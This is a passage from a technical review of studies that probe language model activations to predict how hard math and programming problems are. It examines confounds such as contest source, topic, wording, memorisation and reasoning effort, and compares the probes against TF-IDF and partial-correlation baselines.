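| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.85 | 14.3 | 0.78 | 8.6 |

Changing the language lowers the score by only 0.03 to 0.07, which is good evidence that the probes don't depend mainly on English vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that they measure difficulty itself, because translation leaves formulas and numbers largely unchanged. A probe that responded to long expressions or to a topic such as geometry could transfer just as well.

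The choice of layer matters much more when a probe is applied to other languages than when it is used in its own. Civelli and colleagues took each language's probe from the layer where it did best and applied it to the other languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation fell by 0.18 on average, to about 0.61. When they instead tested probes in their own language at the layer that was best for transfer, which is in the middle of this model, the correlation fell by only 0.014.

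Civelli and colleagues interpret this as two stages: the model first represents difficulty in a form common to all languages, then in a form specific to each. The results for all four models fit this account, though in Llama-3.2-1B the loss from using the later layer was only 0.055. Civelli and colleagues chose both the layer and the ridge penalty using scores on the test problems. With 1,000 test problems, this probably inflates the correlations only slightly, but it makes the exact position of a peak less certain when nearby layers score almost the same.

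Translation quality is another possible weakness. The Italian translations scored 0.83 on an automatic quality measure and the Swahili translations only 0.61, but the measure has no fixed threshold for an acceptable translation. Poor translations would tend to lower the correlations, however, so they are unlikely to have produced the transfer.

### DeepMath and the GSM8K comparison

On DeepMath, Lee and colleagues report correlations of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.87 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are close to the AMC results, but they measure agreement with GPT-4o's ratings. They also fall to between 0.10 and 0.43 after controlling for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first token.

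The average probe scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are also close to the labels. Problems at level 3 average 2.7, those at level 6 average 5.6, and those at level 9 average 9.6. The average is within 0.6 of the label at each of the seven whole-number levels. This is useful to anyone who needs difficulty ratings, not just a ranking, although many individual scores can be far off even when the average is accurate.

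Lee and colleagues then ran their DeepMath probe on GSM8K and found that it gave these problems lower scores. They count this as a successful test on unfamiliar data, since GSM8K consists of school arithmetic and DeepMath is much more advanced. The opposite result would have counted against the probe, but this test is easy to pass. GSM8K problems are mostly short stories about everyday things such as shopping, while DeepMath problems are full of mathematical notation. A rule that gave 3 to every problem without notation and 7 to every problem with it would also separate the two datasets, even though it couldn't identify the harder of two GSM8K problems.

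The comparison also does not test how well the probe ranks problems within GSM8K. Lee and colleagues write that the dataset has no difficulty labels and plot all of its problems at a placeholder value of −1. However, difficulty scores for GSM8K had been available in Easy2Hard-Bench since 2024. These scores are noisy and come from models' results, but they would have allowed a stricter test. Lee and colleagues do test ranking within MATH500, where the correlations are only 0.25 to 0.47.

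### Reasoning tasks outside maths

Results on Codeforces show that probes can predict the difficulty of programming problems, at least with human labels. Two studies from 2026 extend the method to logic and planning, using difficulty pooled across models as the label.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters on Codeforces, MATH and logic puzzles about whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. They estimated difficulty with IRT from the results of 32 models. They probed the final token of the prompt, and also probed activations at ten points while the model wrote its answer, after removing whatever the answer's length could predict. At the best point and layer, the probes explained 22 to 37% of the variation in difficulty on Codeforces for models trained to reason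 at length, and 16 to 50% on the logic puzzles for all models.

An R² of 0.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which is well below the 0.81 that Lugoloobi and Russell found on Codeforces, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. The pooled labels correlate at only 0.55 with the human Codeforces ratings, and removing the effect of length also removes some real differences in difficulty, because harder problems usually lead to longer answers.

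Gjølbye and colleagues compare reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. On Codeforces, probes applied before the answer begins do about equally well on both kinds. On the logic puzzles, probes applied during the answer do better on the ordinary models, with an R² of 0.36 to 0.50, compared with 0.16 to 0.33 on the reasoning models. The 2025 results on AMC are consistent with this, with probe scores for DeepSeek's reasoning versions of Qwen at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters within 0.005 of those for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Training a model to reason for longer doesn't seem to make difficulty easier to predict from its activations.

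*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,040 planning questions of eight types. Some ask about a single step, such as which actions are possible now, and others ask whether a situation can ever be reached. A two-ability version of IRT fitted the language models' results better than the usual one-ability version, so each question has two difficulty values. Huang and colleagues fitted probes on seven question types and tested them on the eighth, which is a much harder test than holding out a random fifth of the problems.

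On held-out question types, the probes had a mean squared error of 3.29 for Qwen3.5-9B and 2.72 for Qwen3.5-27B. A baseline that used only the question type had an error of 4.00, and one that used formal properties of the puzzles had 3.81. The probes therefore generalize somewhat to unfamiliar question types, but their errors remain large. Huang and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest error on the held-out types, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

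Most of the larger model's advantage over the question-type baseline came from formal properties that anyone could compute from the puzzle without a language model. In one of the paper's own checks, removing everything in the activations that these properties could predict raised the error slightly for the smaller model, to 3.37, and much more for the larger one, to 3.60. This result counts against the paper's suggestion that the larger model represents difficulty more explicitly.

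### Which tokens and layers work best

The final token is usually a good place to fit a probe, but not always the best. On Codeforces, half of Lugoloobi and Russell's best probes use the last token, and the rest use one of the four before it. On the maths datasets, the best position can be as far as 16 tokens from the end. Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models encode coding difficulty closer to the end of the prompt than maths difficulty. However, several positions may work almost equally well for maths, in which case small random differences would determine which one scores highest.

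There is less agreement about which layer gives the best probe. Lugoloobi and Russell report that the best probes generally come from the middle of the model. Their best AMC probe is at layer 38 of 80, and their three best Codeforces probes are all close to halfway, but their next two AMC probes come from layers 61 and 74 of 80-layer Qwen models. In the planning study, the best layer was 13 in the smaller model and 52 in the larger one.

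Lee and colleagues, by contrast, emphasise the last layer. They fitted a difficulty direction there and measured how strongly the output of each attention head, in every layer, pointed along it. Hard and easy problems differed most clearly in the last layer. However, this method is biased towards the last layer, because an earlier layer could encode difficulty along a different direction that the measurement would miss. Finding the best layer for prediction would have required fitting a new probe at each layer and comparing the scores.

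Probes for truth also perform worse at the last layer than at earlier ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses 100,000 labels to train truth probes and compares every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models. The best layer is always between 64 and 80% of the way through the model. However, the last layer's disadvantage in probe error shrinks with model size, from 0.084 for the smallest model to 0.018 for the largest.

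For difficulty, the disagreement about which layer is best may matter less than it appears. Ishraq and colleagues could read their length-based difficulty from every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Civelli and colleagues found the best same-language probes around layer 30 of 32, which seems to support Lee and colleagues, but probes from near the middle did almost as well. When performance varies so little between layers, the best layer is weak evidence of where the model computes difficulty.

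## Do probes detect more than topic, wording and source?

A correlation of 0.87 between probe scores and human difficulty doesn't show what the probe responds to. Hard problems tend to come from different contests than easy ones, cover different topics and use different words. A probe that detected only these differences could rank problems well without any information about how hard a particular problem is to solve.

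A probe could predict the AMC labels partly by recognizing which contest a problem came from, because the labels combine six contests of very different levels. Ding and colleagues print examples whose difficulty ranges from 0.13 for an AMC 10 problem to 0.78 for one from the February round of the HMMT. Lugoloobi and Russell drew their 500 problems at random from this mixture, so their training and test problems came largely from the same contests.

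In the toy example below, a probe scores every problem from a hard contest above every problem from an easy one. Within each contest, it ranks the problems no better than chance.

| Problem | Contest | Rank by label | Rank by probe | Label rank minus contest average | Probe rank minus contest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Easy | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Q | Easy | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| R | Easy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
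| S | Hard | 4 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| T | Hard | 5 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| U | Hard | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. The correlation is fairly high even though the probe is useless for judging which of two problems from the same contest is harder.

### Partial correlation

A *partial correlation* measures how well two quantities agree after removing what a third predicts. The last two columns of the table show what remains of each quantity after removing what the contest predicts. Multiplying them row by row and adding the products gives 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero.

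With a single control z, the general formula for quantities x and y is

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

In the example, the contest correlates at 0.88 with both the labels and the probe's ranking. The product of these two correlations is 0.77, the same as the correlation between the probe's ranking and the labels, so the numerator is zero.

### Control tasks

A control task can also isolate an unwanted cue, if the randomised labels keep only that cue. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that assign words to 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

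The linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's *selectivity*. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about what the activations encode.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these random tags don't resemble real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, and the best possible solution is pure memorisation. Shuffling the real labels within groups is less artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will work. Success depends partly on how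 early in the reasoning the activation comes from, so the control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the control probes by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, so they detect more than position.

The equivalent for AMC would be to shuffle the difficulties among problems from the same contest. In the toy example, a probe fitted to the shuffled labels would still separate the two contests and would score 0.77 on average, the same as the original probe, so the original probe's selectivity would be zero. Neither Lugoloobi and colleagues nor Civelli and colleagues report such a control, although the dataset tags every problem with its contest.

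### How far word counts get

Lugoloobi and colleagues do report two baselines that use only the text of the problem. One is its length in words. The other is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which represents a problem by the words it contains and gives more weight to rare ones. In its basic form, the weight of a word is

(times the word appears in the problem) × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of problems and n is the number that contain the word. If 160 of 640 problems contain "number", each use of it counts for ln 4, or 1.4. If 32 contain "polynomial", each use counts for ln 20, or 3.0. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed very common words, reduced the others to their dictionary forms, and fitted a ridge regression to the weights. They fitted the baselines and the probes on 640 AMC problems, used 160 more to choose the settings, and tested on 2,975.

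Length correlates with human difficulty at only 0.15, TF-IDF at 0.72 to 0.74, and the linear probes at 0.83 to 0.87. By the same conversion as before, TF-IDF puts about 76 or 77% of problem pairs in the right order, and the probes 82 to 84%. Guessing gets 50%, so word counts alone provide roughly four fifths of the probes' advantage over guessing.

The gap between TF-IDF and the probes is too large to be random error, which is only about 0.01 with this many test problems. The activations therefore contain information about difficulty that a weighted sum of word counts can't learn from 640 examples. But TF-IDF is a fairly weak baseline, because it ignores word order and learns nothing about words missing from its training problems. A language model is trained on enough mathematics to recognise a topic or a contest's style from many different wordings, so the probe could beat TF-IDF just by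 identifying topic and source better. A stronger baseline would add the contest and topic tags, or use a separate model trained to represent the meaning of texts.

Some of the cues TF-IDF picks up reflect real difficulty, because certain topics are harder for most students and the words in a problem partly reveal which techniques it needs. The baseline shows how much of the ranking can be predicted from vocabulary, but not how much of that is unrelated to real difficulty.

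Surface features are not always this informative. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) tested sentence length, word rarity, grammatical complexity and similar features on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Together, these features explained less than 10% of the variation in how hard the examples were for three small language models to learn. The features did not include the words themselves, so TF-IDF might have done better.

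TF-IDF performs closer to the probes on programming problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether a model would solve a problem from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contest problems, in at least one of five attempts. The probes had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90 for two Qwen2.5-Coder models, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for TF-IDF. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, TF-IDF scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 compared with 0.81.

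### Controlling for topic on DeepMath

Lee and colleagues used partial correlations to test whether their DeepMath probes respond only to topic, prompt length or the model's uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by the *entropy* of the model's prediction for the first token of its answer:

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and p is the probability of each. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is 0. If two tokens are equally likely, it is ln 2, or 0.69. Since the first token is often just the start of a stock phrase, high entropy may mean only that the model has several ways to begin.

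The table gives Spearman correlations with the difficulty labels, which are mostly GPT-4o's ratings.

| Model | Probe | Probe, controlling for entropy, length and topic | Entropy | Entropy, controlling for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.846 | 0.100 | 0.599 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.866 | 0.427 | 0.387 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.820 | 0.291 | 0.175 | −0.083 |

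The probes' partial correlations are all positive, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, but they are much lower than the correlations without the three controls. For Qwen, the probe accounts for only about 1% of the variation in difficulty ranks that the controls leave unexplained (0.100²), compared with about 8% for Llama and 18% for the DeepSeek model. The paper gives no margins of error for these correlations, so it is unclear whether Qwen's 0.100 differs from zero.

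After controlling for the probe's score, first-token entropy has almost no correlation with the labels for the DeepSeek and Llama models, but a correlation of 0.372 for Qwen. The Qwen probe therefore misses some information about the labels that entropy captures. These results don't show that entropy is the better predictor, because its correlation of 0.372 was calculated after controlling for one quantity, and the probe's 0.100 after controlling for three.

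The published figures also give a rough estimate of which control matters most. If all the columns come from the same problems, solving the partial correlation formula gives a correlation between probe and entropy of about 0.51 for Qwen. Controlling for entropy alone would then reduce the Qwen probe's correlation only from 0.85 to 0.79 and the DeepSeek probe's from 0.87 to 0.84, while the Llama probe's would stay at 0.82. Nearly all of the drop must therefore come from topic and length.

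Topic is the more likely cause. Lee and colleagues report a correlation between difficulty and a column headed "Tokens" of 0.002 for Qwen and 0.246 for the DeepSeek model. If this column is prompt length, the figures should be close, because both models split text into tokens in nearly the same way. Either the models saw different problems or the column measures something else, such as answer length. But if length is unrelated to difficulty for Qwen, controlling for length alone could not lower the correlation.

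How much this matters depends on the probe's purpose. A probe that recognises abstract algebra and scores it above prealgebra can help someone sort a mixed collection, but choosing among 50 group theory problems requires the part of the signal that remains after the control. GPT-4o may itself have relied on topic when it rated the problems to produce the labels. A probe that learned to do the same would agree with GPT-4o without matching human difficulty any better.

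### Easy and hard problems from different sources

He and colleagues took most of DeepMath's harder problems from Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site for mathematics, and had GPT-4o rewrite conversational questions in a standard form. Lee and colleagues, however, describe DeepMath as a collection of olympiad problems. Everything below level 5 comes from SimpleRL and is probably contest material, so the easy problems are likely to differ from most of the hard ones in style as well as difficulty, and a probe could use the style to tell them apart. This is an inference from how He and colleagues built the dataset, since Lee and colleagues don't test for it.

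A rough calculation shows that source alone could not produce the reported Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 on a random sample of DeepMath. Suppose a probe could only tell whether a problem came from SimpleRL, and all SimpleRL problems were easier than all the others. If a share q of the test problems came from SimpleRL, the probe's correlation would be about √(3q(1 − q)). In the full dataset q is about 0.08, which gives 0.46.

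If the test set instead contained equal numbers of problems at each whole level from 3 to 9, two of the seven levels would come entirely from SimpleRL, and a probe could reach a correlation of about 0.79 just by recognising problems from those two levels. Lee and colleagues don't state the mix of levels in their test set. The risk is greatest when comparing the two ends of the scale, because a difference between level 3 and level 9 problems could be entirely due to their source.

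Controlling for topic probably removes part of this effect, because the two sources cover different areas of mathematics. A more direct check would be to drop the SimpleRL problems, refit the probe on levels 5 to 9, and see whether the correlation persists.

### Problems the models may have seen

The AMC problems date from about 2000 to 2024, and Ding and colleagues collected most of them from public pages with solutions. Language models were probably trained on many of these pages. A typical page gives the contest, year and problem number, and AMC contests generally put harder problems later. A model that recognised a problem might therefore encode its contest and position in its activations, and these are strong clues to how many students solved it. No published experiment shows that probes use this information, but the AMC studies split their problems at random, so they could not have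 detected whether probes do.

He and colleagues matched 90% of two recent contests to public data, and the same search found matches for 76.6% of MATH500. These rates probably overstate exact copying. For example, they print a match between a question about all routes through a 20 × 20 grid and a contest problem about paths through an 8 × 8 grid that change direction exactly four times. Training on the first question would not give a model the answer to the second.

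Qwen2.5 may have been trained on DeepMath's problems even though DeepMath was released later, because He and colleagues took the problems from datasets and forum posts that were already public. Lee and colleagues argue that the later release leaves little risk of leakage, but this is true only of the GPT-4o ratings, which didn't exist when Qwen2.5 was trained.

The best protection against memorization is to test on problems published after the model's release. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this for LiveCodeBench by splitting the problems by date according to each model's release. The probes still worked, so memory of the test problems can't explain their success there. However, TF-IDF also came closest to the probes on this benchmark, and the labels measured each model's own success, not human difficulty. A similar test for human difficulty could use contests held after a model's training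 data ends.

### Tests that hold a cue fixed

Civelli and colleagues found that AMC probes transfer across 21 languages, and concluded that difficulty is a high-level signal "rather than a byproduct of surface-level language features". But a translated problem still comes from the same contest, so a probe that detected HMMT problems by their mathematical content would also transfer across languages.

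Ranking problems within a subject is a better test of whether probes detect more than topic. Lee and colleagues applied their DeepMath probes to MATH500 and also computed the correlation separately for each of its seven subjects, such as algebra and geometry. The averages were 0.49 for Qwen, 0.22 for the DeepSeek model and 0.43 for Llama, almost the same as the correlations across all subjects. Differences between subjects therefore explain little of the probes' success on MATH500. Its problems also come from a single dataset, so the probes detect something beyond broad topic and source. They don't detect it very precisely, since across all subjects they put 60 to 70% of pairs of problems from different levels in the right order.

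These results are hard to reconcile with the partial correlations on DeepMath. Qwen has the weakest signal on DeepMath after the controls but the strongest on MATH500, while the DeepSeek model shows the opposite pattern. One possible reason is that DeepMath's topic labels are much finer than MATH500's seven subjects, so controlling for them could remove more of the signal. Lee and colleagues don't say how finely they divided the topics.

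GSM8K is another useful comparison because its problems are all short arithmetic stories from one source. The table gives Lugoloobi and colleagues' AUROC results for predicting whether the most common of a model's five answers is correct.

| Dataset | Model | Probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
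| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On GSM8K, word counts are only slightly better than guessing, but the probes still work. The 7B model fails only about 70 of the test problems, so its scores could be off by several hundredths, which is much less than the gap of 0.2.

Probes fitted to MATH also work on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.73 for the 1.5B model and 0.72 for the 7B model. They predict success on GSM8K better than TF-IDF models fitted to GSM8K itself. A difference in style between the two datasets can't raise these scores, because every test problem comes from GSM8K. Transfer is less reliable for models that reason at length. The DeepSeek model's MATH probe scores 0.52 on GSM8K, close to chance, and GPT-OSS-20B's GSM8K probes score only 0.54 to 0.66 on MATH.

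The GSM8K results are the strongest evidence that probes can detect more than vocabulary and source, but they concern a model's own chance of success. The closest equivalent for human difficulty would be to fit a probe on five of the six AMC contests and test how well it ranks problems within the sixth.

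## Do probes find human difficulty or the model's own?

A probe might rank AMC problems well because the activations reflect what students find hard, or because they reflect how likely the model itself is to fail. The first evidence seemed to favour human difficulty. The best AMC probe in Lugoloobi and Russell's study had a correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty, but their best GSM8K probe had a correlation of only 0.58 with pooled model difficulty. Larger models also helped less on GSM8K, where the fitted power law implies that going from 1 to 70 billion parameters closes about 8% of the gap to a perfect ranking, compared with 17% on AMC.

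Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that language models encode how hard problems are for people but are poor at predicting how hard they are for other language models. Their comparison can't establish this, because it uses different problems for the two kinds of difficulty label. A probe can do fairly well on AMC by identifying which contest a problem comes from, while GSM8K problems don't come from contests and vary less in difficulty.

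Noise in the labels could also account for much of the gap. The GSM8K examples that Ding and colleagues print have errors of about 0.2, and the labels' standard deviation is probably about 0.27. If those examples are typical, even a perfect probe would correlate with the GSM8K labels at only 0.7 or 0.8, compared with about 0.97 for AMC. A probe equally good on both datasets might then score 0.88 on AMC and between 0.6 and 0.75 on GSM8K.

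The GSM8K labels also pool the results of many other models, so they say little about whether the probed model will solve a problem.

### Human and model labels for the same problems

In 2026, Lugoloobi and colleagues avoided most of these issues by fitting two sets of probes to the same AMC problems. One set predicts human difficulty, and the other predicts the success rate of the model being probed. The table gives Spearman correlations on the test problems.

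| Target and method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success rate, linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
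| Own success rate, neural network | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

For every model, human difficulty is easier to predict than the model's own. Noise can't explain this for the Qwen models, whose success rates are fairly precise because they come from 50 answers per problem. But TF-IDF, which uses only word counts, shows the same pattern, so the text of a problem apparently contains more information about how students will do than about how a particular model will do.

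The activations improve on TF-IDF by 0.15 to 0.19 in predicting the model's own success, but by only 0.09 to 0.15 in predicting human difficulty. So the higher correlations for human difficulty don't show that the activations mainly encode human difficulty.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether the activations contain information about the model's failures beyond human difficulty. They predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer to an AMC problem would be wrong, using either a probe fitted to the model's own results or the human difficulty label. The probe did better at every level of reasoning effort. A probe that had found only human difficulty could hardly beat the human labels, so the activations must contain further information about this model's failures. That information could be quite simple, since if GPT-OSS-20B is worse at geometry than students are, for example,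 a probe that recognises geometry problems would have an advantage.

### Why does more reasoning make success harder to predict?

Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increases the accuracy of its majority answer on AMC from 60% to 84%, but lowers the success-rate probe's correlation from 0.58 to 0.40. The human-difficulty probe's correlation hardly changes. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning changes how the model represents difficulty, and that human and model difficulty diverge as models improve.

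The correlation may simply fall because a better model leaves fewer failures to rank. Suppose a model never solves a share q of the problems and always solves the rest. Even a perfect predictor then has a Spearman correlation of only about √(3q(1 − q)) with the results, because most problems are tied. This limit is 0.85 at the low-effort failure rate and 0.64 at the high-effort one. Real success rates take more than two values, so the true limits are higher, but they should also fall as failures become rarer. As a share of these rough limits, the probe's correlation drops only from 68% to 63%.

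TF-IDF's correlation with the success rate also falls, from 0.42 to 0.25, which is proportionally more than the probe's drop. Because TF-IDF never uses the activations, a change in how the model represents difficulty can't explain its drop.

The AUROC should be a fairer measure because it doesn't depend directly on the share of failures. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the average AUROC for predicting whether the majority answer is right falls from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Over the same range, accuracy on MATH rises from 86.6% to 92.0%. The average covers MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, and the results differ greatly among the three. The table also includes AMC, which is not part of the average.

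| Test set | Low effort | Medium | High | Failures at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | About 400 of 5,000 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | About 74 of 1,319 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 2 of 30 |
| AMC | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | About 485 of 2,975 |

About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, where the high-effort score depends on how the probe ranks two failures. Guessing on such a test would give scores that vary by about 0.2 either side of 0.5. The score does not fall on MATH, the largest test set.

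The same small test set also affects the paper's conclusion that success is easier to predict when the model gives a single deterministic answer than when it takes a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC is 0.84 for single answers and 0.76 for majority votes, but the AUROC on MATH alone is 0.84 for both.

The decline on AMC is too large to be chance. It may be partly due to a shortage of failures in the training data. The AMC probes were trained on 640 problems, of which the model probably failed about 250 at low effort and 100 at high effort. The MATH probes had 6,000 training problems, including nearly 500 failures even at high effort. The AMC failures that remain at high effort may also be harder to predict by any method, perhaps because more of them come from chance slips or misread answers. Between low and high effort, TF-IDF and the probe both lose about a third of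 their advantage over guessing.

However, fewer failures can't fully explain why some probes perform worse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solves 91.4% of MATH, the same share as GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, but its probe has an AUROC of only 0.74. The probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size and family, scores 0.84. Training on another model's reasoning may have made the DeepSeek model's success less predictable, though it is unclear why.

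Lugoloobi and colleagues also offer as evidence that the two kinds of difficulty diverge a drop in the correlation between the success probe's scores and human difficulty, from about 0.65 to about 0.45 at higher effort. The probe's correlation with the success rate falls by roughly the same proportion, so a noisier probe could produce both drops. The two kinds of difficulty may well diverge as models start solving problems that most students fail, but comparing human difficulty directly with the success rate would test this better than comparing a probe's predictions with each.

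Replacing the linear probe with a neural network raises the average AUROC at high effort from 0.64 to 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is still in the activations but in a non-linear form. The result is inconclusive, though, because the network does worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K, and its higher average comes entirely from ranking the two AIME failures better. Its correlation with AMC success rates at high effort is only 0.11. The network probably overfitted, since it has hundreds of thousands of weights and was trained on 640 problems.

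### Budgets and luck

Model difficulty can also change with settings that don't appear in the prompt. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gave two small models different limits on how many tokens they could write for MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. The results exclude problems a model could solve almost immediately. When the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share that Ministral-3 3B solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4 E4B stayed at 10 to 12%. A probe on the prompt gives a problem the same score whatever the limit, so its training labels have to come from runs with the same limit the model will have in use.

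A probe that reads the end of the prompt also can't predict which attempts at a problem will succeed. If a model solves a problem on half of its attempts, the activation at that point is the same for the successes and the failures. Bulut shows that a probe can have this limitation even when it reads activations from the answer itself, and that the limitation is easy to overlook. Using 256 answers per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Bulut fitted a probe to activations from just after the answer's fourth token. The probe had an AUROC of 0.85 when the comparison mixed attempts at different problems, because it had learned which problems the model tends to fail. When the comparison was between attempts at the same problem, its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

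In the same data, scoring each attempt by the model's success rate on its other 255 attempts at the problem gives an AUROC of 0.98. A probe with an AUROC of 0.85 therefore misses a lot of information about how hard problems are for the model, though some of that information may be impossible to know before the model has worked on the problem.

### A network trained on whole answers

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, predict a model's success with a *value function*, an idea from reinforcement learning. The value of an unfinished answer is the expected quality of the finished one. Suppose a model chooses a good approach to a problem 60% of the time and then succeeds in 90% of cases. Otherwise it chooses a poor approach and succeeds in 40%. The value before it starts answering is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, which is the model's success rate on the problem.

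To learn this function, Zhu and colleagues have the model write answers, and train a small network F on the activation at each token. If R is the reward for the finished answer, such as 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one, the network minimises the sum of the squared errors

δₜ = γF(sₜ₊₁) − F(sₜ)

where sₜ is the model's state after t tokens and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. At the last token, R replaces F(sₜ₊₁). The reward enters only at the end, but training gradually passes it back, because each prediction has to match the one that follows it. This method, called *temporal-difference learning*, gives the network something to learn from at every token of an answer. To rate a new problem, it needs only the state before the first token.

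In the tests, a problem counts as easy if the model gets it right all three times it tries. These labels are noisy, since a problem the model solves 80% of the time has only a 51% chance of counting as easy. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the method has an AUROC of 0.93 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, but only 0.67 on GSM8K. The model does no better than guessing when asked directly how hard a GSM8K problem is.

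Zhu and colleagues' method uses a two-layer network, so a good score shows that the activations contain information about difficulty, but is not evidence that a linear probe could find it. For example, if a model fails when exactly one of two numbers in its activation is high, and succeeds when both are high or both are low, a two-layer network can separate the failures from the successes, but no weighted sum can.

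### Correctness probes trained on trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a method that is simpler than a fitted probe. They average a model's final-token activations over the questions that it answers correctly, do the same for the questions that it gets wrong, and subtract:

w = μ(correct) − μ(wrong)

The probe scores a new question by how far its activation lies along w. A few thousand questions are enough for the method to reach its full accuracy.

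The direction was fitted on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and tested on other questions without refitting. Across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88 for naming the country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 for simple sums, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K.

The GSM8K result is a failure of transfer, so it doesn't show that probes can't predict success in maths. The probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted to GSM8K itself reached 0.72 to 0.78 for the two Qwen2.5-Math models. The test was also unusual, because the six models solved only 11 to 44% of the GSM8K problems, while Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a general-purpose Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solves 69% with a single answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' prompts probably led the models to answer without writing out their working, so the scores probably don't measure how well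 the models could solve the problems with written working.

Even for factual questions, activations don't always predict correctness much better than features of the prompt do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a correctness probe with baselines that use only prompt features, such as the question's category. The probe was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, a difference within the range of random error.

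### Another model's activations work as well

If a probe finds something specific to the model, that model's own activations should predict its success better than another model's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. For each model, they fitted probes to predict whether it would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question.

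A model's own activations gave no consistent advantage overall. This could be misleading, because both models are right or both are wrong on about 75% of maths questions, so a probe on another model's activations can do well by predicting that other model's success. Ashuach and colleagues repeated the test on questions that only one of the two models got right, and added a 32-billion-parameter model. A model's own activations then scored 0.015 to 0.034 higher in AUROC than the best alternative on TriviaQA, but 0.004 to 0.011 lower on MATH.

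The difference between the subjects makes sense, because whether a model remembers someone's year of birth depends on the details of its training, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem. For maths, these probes mostly detect what makes a problem hard for language models of roughly this kind, so "the model's own difficulty" is a slightly misleading name for what they find. This is evidence against Lugoloobi and Russell's suggestion that models are poor at predicting what is hard for other models.

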